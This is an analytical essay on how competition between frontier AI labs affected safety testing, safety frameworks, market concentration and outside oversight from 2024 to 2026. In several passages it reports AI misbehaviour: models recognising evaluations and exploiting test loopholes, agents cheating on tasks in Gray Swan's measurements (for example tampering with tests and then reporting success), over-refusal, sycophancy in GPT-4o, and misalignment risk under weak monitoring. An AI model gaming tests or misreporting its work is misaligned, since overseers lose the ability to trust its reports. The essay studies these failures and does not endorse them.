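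Anthropic may have gained more. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at the company had about doubled. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capability and safety, before METR reached conclusions on it.

If two labs started level and one improved by 28 points a year while the other improved by 14, the first would be seven points ahead after six months, about as far as GPT-4 was ahead of Claude 2. Claude Fable 5.2, released four days after METR's assessment, scored about six points above Epoch AI's trend line, close to the top of the trend's 90% range for that date. This comparison is imprecise because the index was updated between the two calculations. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 in the top two within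 the month, so any advantage had not yet produced a lasting lead.

Korinek and Vipra also describe a slower way that dominance could return. In many online platform markets, companies competed fiercely and lost heavily for years, until most gave up and the survivors raised their profits. The same could happen to AI labs if the cost of a leading model grows faster than the market for it. Doubts like Friar's about paying for computing contracts make this plausible, but rising revenue could support several labs for a long time.

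Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could weaken the feedback loop by requiring labs to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. Labs already do some of this when they sell their newest models, since a rival's engineers can also benefit from a better coding agent. A lab that keeps its best model for internal use doesn't help its rivals in this way. Forcing it to share the model would keep the competition closer, but would also give more people access to dangerous abilities. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety may limit how far such rules can go.

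## 2024 to 2026: safety testing and promises when rivals are close

A lab can release a model sooner by shortening its safety work. Since 2024, employees and outside critics have accused leading labs of rushing tests, publishing safety reports late and weakening their promises. The labs reject some of these accusations, and over the same period they adopted protections that no lab had when GPT-4 came out.

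Most of the public evidence comes from documents the labs write themselves. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, which Google calls a model card, is the report on testing and risks that a lab publishes with a model.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that testers had one week to check GPT-4o, which came out that May, for catastrophic risks. Three people told the newspaper that some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

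A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough for the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with management that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

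Because of the fallback, a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to choose between releasing a dangerous model and cancelling the launch. But the plan helped only with problems that testers could find and understand within days. OpenAI had warned its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews the results, that it would have little time to study them, and reviewers in a hurry can easily mistake an unclear result for a good one.

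Competition could explain why the launch date was so firm. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. With two more weeks of testing, OpenAI would have launched after the conference but still kept first place on the ECI, which it held until Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. However, OpenAI could not have known in May how long its lead would last, and the employees who complained blamed their own leaders rather than a particular rival.

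### From months to days

Held had promised more time for safety testing. Less than a year later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

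OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the report, explains how these tests work. OpenAI first gives each new frontier model automated tests that stand in for a dangerous ability. One such test might ask how to solve problems in the laboratory production of a pathogen. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest danger. If the model scores lower, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, evaluations by outsiders or attacks on the model by human experts.

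The number of days a lab spends on testing is a poor measure of how carefully it tests. Automation can save a lot of time without reducing the amount of testing. If ten experts each grade 20 answers a day, they need ten working days to grade 2,000, while a grading program might need an hour and could repeat the test on every new version. GPT-4 was also a new generation of model that OpenAI had to work out how to test, whereas many later releases were smaller updates. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that reasoning methods allow more frequent improvements, sometimes without a major new training run.

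Some kinds of evidence can't be gathered quickly, however. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests could no longer show that the risk was low, though they could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies end. From March to August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released models about every five weeks. At that pace, a company would release about three more models during a four-month study of one.

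Automated tests before release have also become harder to trust. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that models now more often recognise that they are in a test, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests. A lab that runs a test a thousand times may learn little if the model would behave differently in real use. This problem would exist without competition, but a lab with close rivals has less time to solve it before each release.

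### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 but did not publish its model card until mid-April. The company said this first version was experimental, it had tested the model before release, and it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But the public was already using the experimental version. When the card appeared, outside experts complained that it gave few details about tests for dangerous abilities.

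Google had a strong competitive reason to release Gemini 2.5 Pro before its card was ready. The model came out on 25 March and led the ECI for only about three weeks, until OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. If Google had waited for the card, the model would probably never have been first.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4 without one and did not publish a model card until August. OpenAI's reason would be hard to apply to Grok 4, which came within 0.6 points of first place.

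A lab may have run safety tests even if it hasn't published a report, but the timing of publication affects what the tests can achieve. A lab that must publish its results on release day has a reason to delay the release if they look bad. If it publishes three weeks later, people have already been using the model, and critics can only ask the lab to withdraw it. A lab can also decide for itself when its promise to report applies by calling a model "experimental" or "not a frontier model".

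### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety researcher who left OpenAI warned that even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up", which pushes every lab to speed up (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The three leading labs have all responded to this pressure by making some of their safeguards depend on what other labs do.

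OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It considered a model high-risk if it could significantly increase the danger of severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI announced it.

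The main clauses of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describe when Anthropic must be more careful than its basic promises require. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists rivals' models among the factors the company considers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

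| Lab and date | Situation | What the lab may or must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards against that danger | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support this |
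| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | It must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All rivals that have, or will soon have, such a model can make strong safety arguments | It must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary | Anthropic needs strong evidence about every such rival |
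| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards against misuse | It may judge that its own release adds little risk | The comparison is one of several factors, with no stated duty to stay more protective than the rival |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do this. Google DeepMind may consider its protection against model theft acceptable if it matches or exceeds the security of similar models at other companies.

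Suppose two labs have both adopted OpenAI's clause, and both score 90 on a 100-point scale of safeguards. If a third lab releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 50, each of the first two may drop to 51, as long as this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. The clause prevents either lab from becoming the least careful, but it lets the least careful lab's safeguards determine how far the others can lower theirs.

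The two labs could also weaken their safeguards in response to each other, without a third lab involved. A lab knows its own hidden protections better than its rival's, so each may underestimate the other. Suppose both labs start with a score of 90 and each underestimates the other by 10 points. The first lab sees its rival at 80 and lowers its own score to 81. The second then sees the first at 71 and goes down to 72, after which the first sees the second at 62 and goes down to 63. At every step, each lab believes it is the more careful one. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation is meant to prevent this, but it works only if labs can get reliable information about each other's safeguards.

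The condition about overall risk also has a weakness. Suppose attackers choose whichever model is easiest to misuse, and the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1% if both labs have strong safeguards, 1% if one lab's safeguards are weak and 1.1% if both labs' are. Once one lab has weak safeguards, the other adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk by weakening its own. When both are weak, each lab can correctly argue that strengthening its safeguards alone would barely help, although together they could remove one percentage point of risk. Google DeepMind's reasoning about added risk has the same problem.

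If two labs with Anthropic's policy are level and both have strong safeguards that they can demonstrate, each must match the other's safeguards, so both stay strong. If both have weak safeguards, neither has to delay, because neither has a lead or a careful rival. Either situation can last. A third lab with weak safeguards would release both from the duty to match each other, since the condition covers all competitors with such a model.

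This condition becomes harder to meet as more labs get close. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of demonstrating strong safeguards, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two rivals but only 48% with seven. By September 2026, eight companies were within about six months of the best model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where these commitments don't apply, but it does not promise to pause.

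### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic had widened its exception for rivals before. In 2023, it planned to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of its policy, from October 2024, allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

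*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains how the February 2026 version of the policy reversed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements for future models and could lower them if rivals did not follow. Now it starts with weaker requirements and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also dropped its promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

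Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. This is the most direct evidence that competition has weakened a lab's promises, though a company that gives up a burdensome promise has an interest in blaming its rivals. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful labs continued, those labs would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that some protections may be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, judged that defending a model against theft by the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

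Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change but became more positive. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally. The old promise had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause. The researchers preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, but still thought the change made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

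As of July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one lab pauses for safety while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen. The policy is therefore evidence of what Anthropic is willing to promise, but not evidence that it has released a model it would once have held back.

### The race to the top

Anthropic had hoped that its first framework would start a "race to the top", in which competition gives labs a reason to improve their safeguards. One lab shows that a safeguard is workable, others copy it to avoid looking careless, and governments can then turn the common practice into law. Customers and employees can add pressure by preferring the safer company.

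Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks by December 2025. All 12 included protections for released models. Nine described the conditions under which the company would stop a release, and eight described when it would stop developing a model.

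Labs also introduced protections that were expensive and reduced users' goodwill. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check requests and answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using its stricter safeguards in May 2025, and some rivals adopted similar classifiers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union began to require safety frameworks from leading developers, so the last step in Anthropic's argument has partly happened too.

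Competition for staff may have helped safety, because a lab that neglects it can lose researchers to a rival. Jan Leike, who led a team at OpenAI working on the safety of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. The risk of losing researchers matters only if enough valuable employees are willing to leave.

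In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 generally behaved well. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy. Its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

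A rival's tests of a model can be more convincing than the lab's own report, because the rival has the skill to find faults and little reason to hide them. But as Felstead points out, the exercise covered only models that were already public, possibly because the labs feared that closer cooperation would attract attention from competition authorities. The results therefore came too late to delay the release of those models, though they could improve later ones.

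Companies have good reason to pay more for an AI agent that rarely fails. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a firm's own customers from those that harm other people. Markets give firms a reason to prevent the first kind, but too little to prevent catastrophes that mostly affect outsiders.

Suppose a safety check costs a lab $5 million a year and prevents $20 million of failures in its customers' work. The lab can charge for the improvement, and competitors have to match it. Now suppose a second check also costs $5 million and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. This is worth $100 million a year to the public, but customers don't get a noticeably better product, so the lab mainly ends up with higher costs than its rivals.

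The race to the top has therefore worked best for measures that customers value or that cost little to copy. Frameworks spread even though most customers don't ask for them, which suggests that governments, employees and concern for reputation mattered more than sales. The most expensive measures are harder to spread this way. Google DeepMind warns that some protections are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them, and it had already described security against theft as a collective-action problem (Google DeepMind, 2025).

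Imitation can also weaken safety frameworks. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use its 2026 changes as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones.

### Labs under similar pressure behave differently

If competition alone determined how careful labs are, labs with similar models and close rivals would behave alike. The table gives two measures of their behavior. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 grades companies in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios.

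| Company | Safety grade | Model tested by Gray Swan | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI | D | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The first three models are among the most capable available, yet Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra, and Grok 4.7 cheated more than 60 times as often as Astra. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times as often as Neon, which is also a Google model. Google faced the same rivals with both, so competition between labs can't fully explain the difference. Training methods and the amount of work that went into each model probably matter a great deal.

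Labs also differ in what they promise, so they evidently have some freedom to choose how they respond to pressure. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halt development of a model with the most dangerous capabilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its more general promise to pause.

Still, these differences don't prove that competition has no effect. If competition doubled every model's cheating rate, Grok 4.7 would still cheat more than 60 times as often as Astra. Competition may also put more pressure on labs that are behind. In the index, the companies with the best models got the highest safety grades, while xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies all got a D or D−. That fits the idea that trailing labs cut more corners, but the leaders may also have more money for safety work and more staff who care about it.

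The two measures are also narrow. The safety index relies heavily on what companies publish, so it favours labs that write a lot about safety. Gray Swan's test covers a fault that many customers would notice, such as an agent reporting that a program works after tampering with the tests. Competition for business customers gives labs a reason to fix this. A low cheating rate is therefore weak evidence of how much a lab spends on preventing disasters that customers don't pay it to prevent.

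### What it would take to show that competition is the cause

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months when it was far ahead, and GPT-4o for one week when rivals were close. Competition may have contributed to the shorter testing, but automation, experience and the type of release also changed in the same period, and two models from one lab are too few to separate these influences. Every frontier lab had close rivals from 2024 to 2026, so none can serve as a comparison. Trailing labs are not a suitable comparison either, because they also face competition and differ from the leaders in money, staff and management.

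The dates of o3's announcement and release don't show whether OpenAI tested it adequately. The company released the model almost four months after announcing it, and five days after the report about shortened tests. Testers could have had months with an early version and only days with the final one. That might have been enough if the two versions were nearly identical, but not if late training had added a dangerous ability.

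A lab's testing plans from before a rival's unexpected release would provide better evidence. If managers then cut the hours of expert work, dropped a test or refused to move a launch date, and their messages mentioned the rival, competition would be a convincing explanation. If expert hours stayed the same while computers graded the answers faster, automation would better explain the shorter schedule. Labs could publish much of this with each system card by stating when testers received the final version, how many hours they spent on it and which tests they could not finish.

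## 2025 and 2026: what it means for safety that only a few labs lead

Although eight companies were close to the best model by September 2026, far fewer control most of the chips, money and customers.

### Who has the chips, the money and the customers

Even incomplete data can show that a market is concentrated, because its HHI is at least the sum of the squares of the known shares. Vipra and Korinek cite a bank's February 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the chips that most labs use to train and run models. Their figures for 2023 give ChatGPT 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so one can also combine the first two shares. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) puts OpenAI's share of AI services sold to consumers at about 60%.

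| Market | Known shares | HHI is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPUs, February 2024 | Nvidia 98% | 9,604 |
| Generative AI by seller, 2023 | ChatGPT 39%, Microsoft 30%, Google 7% | 2,470 |
| Generative AI by model developer, 2023 | OpenAI 69%, Google 7% | 4,810 |
| AI services for consumers, January 2026 | OpenAI 60% | 3,600 |

All four figures are above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The GPU estimate leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips was lower.

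Training costs limit the number of labs that can compete. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that Google's first Gemini model cost $630 million to train, with about three-quarters of that going to computing power. If costs kept growing at the long-run rate of 3.1-fold a year, training would cost about $19 billion after three more years. That is only a projection, and DeepSeek has shown that a lab can match an older model for much less.

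Anthropic's filings for its planned stock market listing show that its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The number of companies paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss.

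Anthropic has $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and it excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. Few newcomers could persuade suppliers to sign contracts of this size.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

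Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, and Google had an option to buy $10 billion in shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic had in turn promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service by April 2036. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (about $7.8 billion), up from 11% in 2023.

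These ties are common in the industry. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection, three of the six AI companies whose investors Vipra and Korinek listed in 2024.

Some partners compete with the labs they supply. Google trains Gemini, and SpaceX owns the lab that trains Grok. Tully names SpaceX among the partners in Anthropic's infrastructure contracts. The cloud companies have little formal control over Anthropic, which issues a class of shares without general voting rights mainly to strategic partners. But a supplier can still have influence if a lab can't quickly replace the supplier's computing power or half of the lab's own sales.

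### How a small field could help safety

Fewer labs are easier to monitor and to bring to an agreement. An agreement among three labs requires trust between three pairs, while one among eight requires it between 28. If a thorough outside review takes ten specialists per lab, reviewing three labs takes 30 and reviewing eight takes 80. Concentrated computing power also helps, because a government could require a few cloud companies to report very large training runs instead of looking for every lab that might attempt one.

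A large lab can also spread the cost of safety research over more customers. If labs spend 5% of their revenue on it, one lab with $10 billion in revenue can fund a $500 million programme, while ten labs with $1 billion each can fund $50 million programmes. Unless the ten share their results, they will duplicate much of each other's work.

But a rich lab doesn't have to spend the money on safety, and its contracts can make caution expensive. Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70%, or $441 billion, of its $630 billion in infrastructure agreements. If those payments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $3.7 billion a month, even while holding back a new model. It could still sell its older models, but customers might leave for a rival's newer one.

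### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

A leading lab can also decide who gets a dangerous model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic at first gave its bug-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners.

The aim was to give defenders a head start. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to write, test and distribute a fix for every flaw they find. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders can fix 150 a month. If attackers get a similar model after three months, 550 flaws will remain, compared with 100 if it takes them six months.

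But Anthropic could control only its own model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, available in the same month, was only three points behind Mythos Preview on the cybersecurity index. If that gap is accurate, defenders' head start depended almost as much on OpenAI's safeguards as on Anthropic's restraint. A lab with a one-year lead could have given defenders a year's head start on its own.

The restriction probably cost Anthropic money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counted the delay among several decisions that were good for safety and bad for business. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that these decisions were costly, but thought that other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to make several of them. The release shows that a lab can restrict a model while competing with other labs, but it is weaker evidence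 of how much a lab would give up voluntarily.

It also gave one company a great deal of power. Anthropic chose which organisations could look for their own weaknesses first, and the others had to wait or rely on fixes from the partners.

### One flaw in many places

When many customers depend on one model, one fault can affect them all at once. Suppose ten sectors, such as banking and health care, use AI models that each have a 1% chance per year of a serious hidden flaw.

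| Number of independent models | Chance that at least one sector fails | Chance that three or more sectors fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, one per sector | 9.6% | 0.01% |
| Three, used by four, three and three sectors | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| One, used by all ten sectors | 1.0% | 1.0%, and all ten fail together |

In each case, an average of one sector fails every ten years. But with a single model the failures all happen at once, so no sector can help another.

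The flattering version of GPT-4o was a mild example of how quickly one supplier's fault can spread, because a single update changed ChatGPT's default model in two days. An advantage of having one supplier is that OpenAI could also withdraw the update for everyone within days. A subtler fault, or one that did its damage within hours, would leave less time to correct it.

Adding labs reduces this risk by less than the table suggests, because their models aren't fully independent. Labs train their models on much of the same text, with similar methods, and sometimes on answers from other labs' models. Several labs may also run their models in the same company's data centres. Customers who can switch quickly to another model have some protection, but only if that model doesn't have the same flaw.

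### What outsiders can check

Regulators and the public know little about a lab's most capable models except what the lab tells them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, but the public learned of the gap only after it had ended.

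Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed another part of the document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" in February, but had since raised it to "low". The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic's internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

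Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have censored or blocked their review, though it did neither. Their agreement that the risk was low is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it can't rule out problems that Anthropic missed or left out.

METR got much more access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition can therefore make safety evidence harder to publish, because facts that show how dangerous a research programme is may also help a rival copy it.

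METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. It could also disagree publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets these thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the threshold for automated AI research since the previous report.

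More access won't solve the problem if labs make claims that nobody knows how to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove. A model may score well on a test of its behaviour only because its training taught it to do well on such tests. With only a few labs, inspectors could study each one in depth, but they would have fewer independent results to compare and a greater need to stay on good terms with each lab.

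### Influence over the law

Industries with few firms often lobby well, because each firm gets a large share of the benefit. Suppose a weaker rule is worth $900 million to an industry and the campaign for it costs $100 million. One of three equal labs would gain $300 million and could sensibly pay for the whole campaign. If there were 30 equal labs, each would gain $30 million and would rather let the others pay.

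On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

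Mowshowitz considered the bill stronger than the proposed Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it restricted state law so much that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the draft among actions that he thought conflicted with Anthropic's stated concern about safety.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law, when supporting regulation was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the leaked draft better. So Anthropic has used its influence both for and against stronger regulation. But the public could object to the draft only because someone leaked it, and the bill would have governed Anthropic itself.

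Amodei also wrote that a company can raise industry standards far more effectively if it is at the frontier. That is plausible, since lawmakers and rivals pay more attention to a leader. This argument also gives a safety-minded lab a reason to keep racing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is racing for influence or revenue.

Very few people may control how a lab uses this influence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company they own. An independent trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect and remove a majority of the board, which is a real check on the founders. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The arrangement protects Anthropic from investors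 who want quick profits, but it gives the rest of the public no vote.

### One Western project or several

Some people want to merge the leading Western labs into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), much as the United States concentrated its work on the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether that would be wise. Forethought presents it as a rough note for discussion.

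The main attraction of a merged project is that it could use some of the Western labs' lead of about seven months over Chinese labs for testing. Three separate Western labs that are level with one another can't safely do this, because a lab that waits falls behind the other two.

Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce racing as much as this suggests. Teams inside one project may still compete to have their model chosen, and governments could use regulation to slow a race between separate labs. Competition also gives labs a reason to examine each other's systems for faults, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A single project would lose this check, and a researcher who objected to its safety decisions could not move to a rival.

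Critics of the paper think a single project would be harder to steal from. With the same total resources, it would have to secure one set of software instead of three. If each of three labs has a 10% chance of having its model stolen in a year, the chance that at least one does is 27%. A merged project would be a more tempting target, but even a 20% chance of theft would be an improvement. People who favor several projects reply that the American government could protect two to five of them almost as well as one. They also expect a national project to be so large that just as many people would know its secrets.

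A merger might not speed up development. It would pool chips and staff, but one management would probably do worse than the best of several competing companies. People who want more time for safety might welcome slower progress, as long as Chinese labs didn't catch up.

Forethought finds it very unclear whether a single project would be better overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be worse because it would concentrate too much power. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, focuses entirely on the same worry, though it accepts that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Governments and companies currently need many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse to help with an abuse of power. An organisation whose AI could do most of their work would need far fewer of them.

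How serious this danger is depends largely on how fast AI can improve itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI then progresses so fast that it becomes a world government in practice. It also considers a future in which progress meets obstacles and competitors soon catch up. Events since 2024 have been closer to the second case, because rivals have matched even large advances within months, but a merger would remove the nearest rivals.

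One proposal would merge only the largest basic training runs into a single, closely supervised project, and private companies would compete to adapt and sell the resulting models. The project could not sell anything, so it could not charge monopoly prices or use profits for lobbying. The proposal would end the race in the West to build ever larger basic models. However, much of the progress since late 2024 has come from training models to reason after that stage, so companies could still race to add dangerous abilities unless the rules also covered later training.

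Forethought recommends working to make either arrangement safer rather than campaigning for a merger. That seems sensible while the answer is so uncertain. Better security and outside inspection would help whether there is one project or five.

### The case for fierce competition

Frazier, a legal scholar, wants more labs. He argues that companies without strong rivals charge more for worse products and help write rules that protect their position. Broad safety rules can have a similar effect without any lobbying, because developers may stick to methods that regulators already know even when a new method would be safer.

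If several labs offer similar capability, a customer can also choose the safest. Frazier suggests that business leaders have been slower to adopt Grok than some versions of ChatGPT because of Grok's reputation for risk. This pressure works only if models differ in safety and customers can compare their risks. Like other market pressure, it does little to prevent disasters that mainly affect people other than the labs and their customers.

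Frazier's historical evidence is weaker. He notes that in the 1880s, a 20-word telegram cost 25 cents in England, while a ten-word telegram cost 38 cents in the United States, where Western Union dominated. The American price per word was about three times as high. But Britain had nationalised its telegraphs in 1870, so the cheaper service came from a state monopoly. The comparison is evidence against an unregulated private monopoly, but it doesn't show that competition was the remedy.

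Frazier also says a concentrated market practically guarantees stagnation. A few companies hold most of the AI market, yet capability has risen quickly and prices for a given level of capability have collapsed. His argument is stronger against a merger or a single dominant lab than against a handful of labs that compete hard. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, who would profit if both did well, told Axios that one dominant lab would be the bigger worry, because government customers need to compare suppliers on price and on compliance with their rules.

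Frazier concedes that having more labs at the frontier may raise the risk of the worst outcomes, such as loss of control or the theft of a model. He accepts that risk because he considers the harm from stagnation certain and the harm from new technology only possible. But a small chance of an irreversible disaster can outweigh a certain but repairable loss, so the comparison depends on how likely and how large the disaster would be.

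Some of his remedies would help even if the number of leading labs stayed the same. He proposes joint research, modelled on the American chip makers' consortium Sematech, on problems that every lab shares, including alignment. This would reduce duplicated safety work. He also wants public computing centres. These are unlikely to produce a new frontier lab when one existing lab has commitments of $895 billion, but they could let independent researchers study models without asking a lab for chips.

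### How far open-weight models limit restraint

If every leading lab withholds a dangerous ability, the public still gets it when an open-weight model catches up, which took several months in 2026. Anyone can then download the model, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it where no lab can monitor it.

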